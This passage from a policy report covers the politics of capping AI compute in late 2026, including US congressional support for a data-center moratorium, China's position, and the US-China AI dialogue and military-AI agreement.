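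Manufacturers accepted the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals partly because they could sell substitutes. AI developers have no substitute for chips, so a cap would cost the industry much more. Cheating on the protocol also leaves evidence in the air, whereas a hidden data center emits nothing that would identify it from another continent. When emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase from monitoring stations and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

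### Where governments stood in December 2026

The Trump administration opposes limits on American compute. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. On December 3, he signed a law to speed up permits. The limits his administration supports, such as its November controls on rented chips, apply to China.

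Support in Congress has grown since March, when most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium. On November 17, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats called for the bill's passage, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which helps decide what reaches the House floor. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a national moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress*.

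The sponsors will have to introduce their bill again, because bills expire when a new Congress begins in January. If it passed and Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. They are very unlikely to get that many votes, since the bill divided even Democrats in 2026. Analysts expect gridlock while Trump holds the veto. One analyst quoted in The National, Mark McCarthy of Georgetown University, thinks the new Congress is more likely to protect households from paying for data centers' power.

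China has not endorsed a compute cap either. President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that the two countries should keep AI "under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That goal is compatible with building much more compute, and Chinese companies were spending at record rates that autumn.

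In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular discussions about AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

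In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Bessent said this would not change the competition between the countries, and that American developers needed to keep their lead. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice. A compute cap would need far more detailed checks than this agreement.

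Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he reasons that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to share.

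Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and share information. The incident channel would fit that first stage. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but registering chips or admitting inspectors would be a much larger step than anything they have agreed so far.
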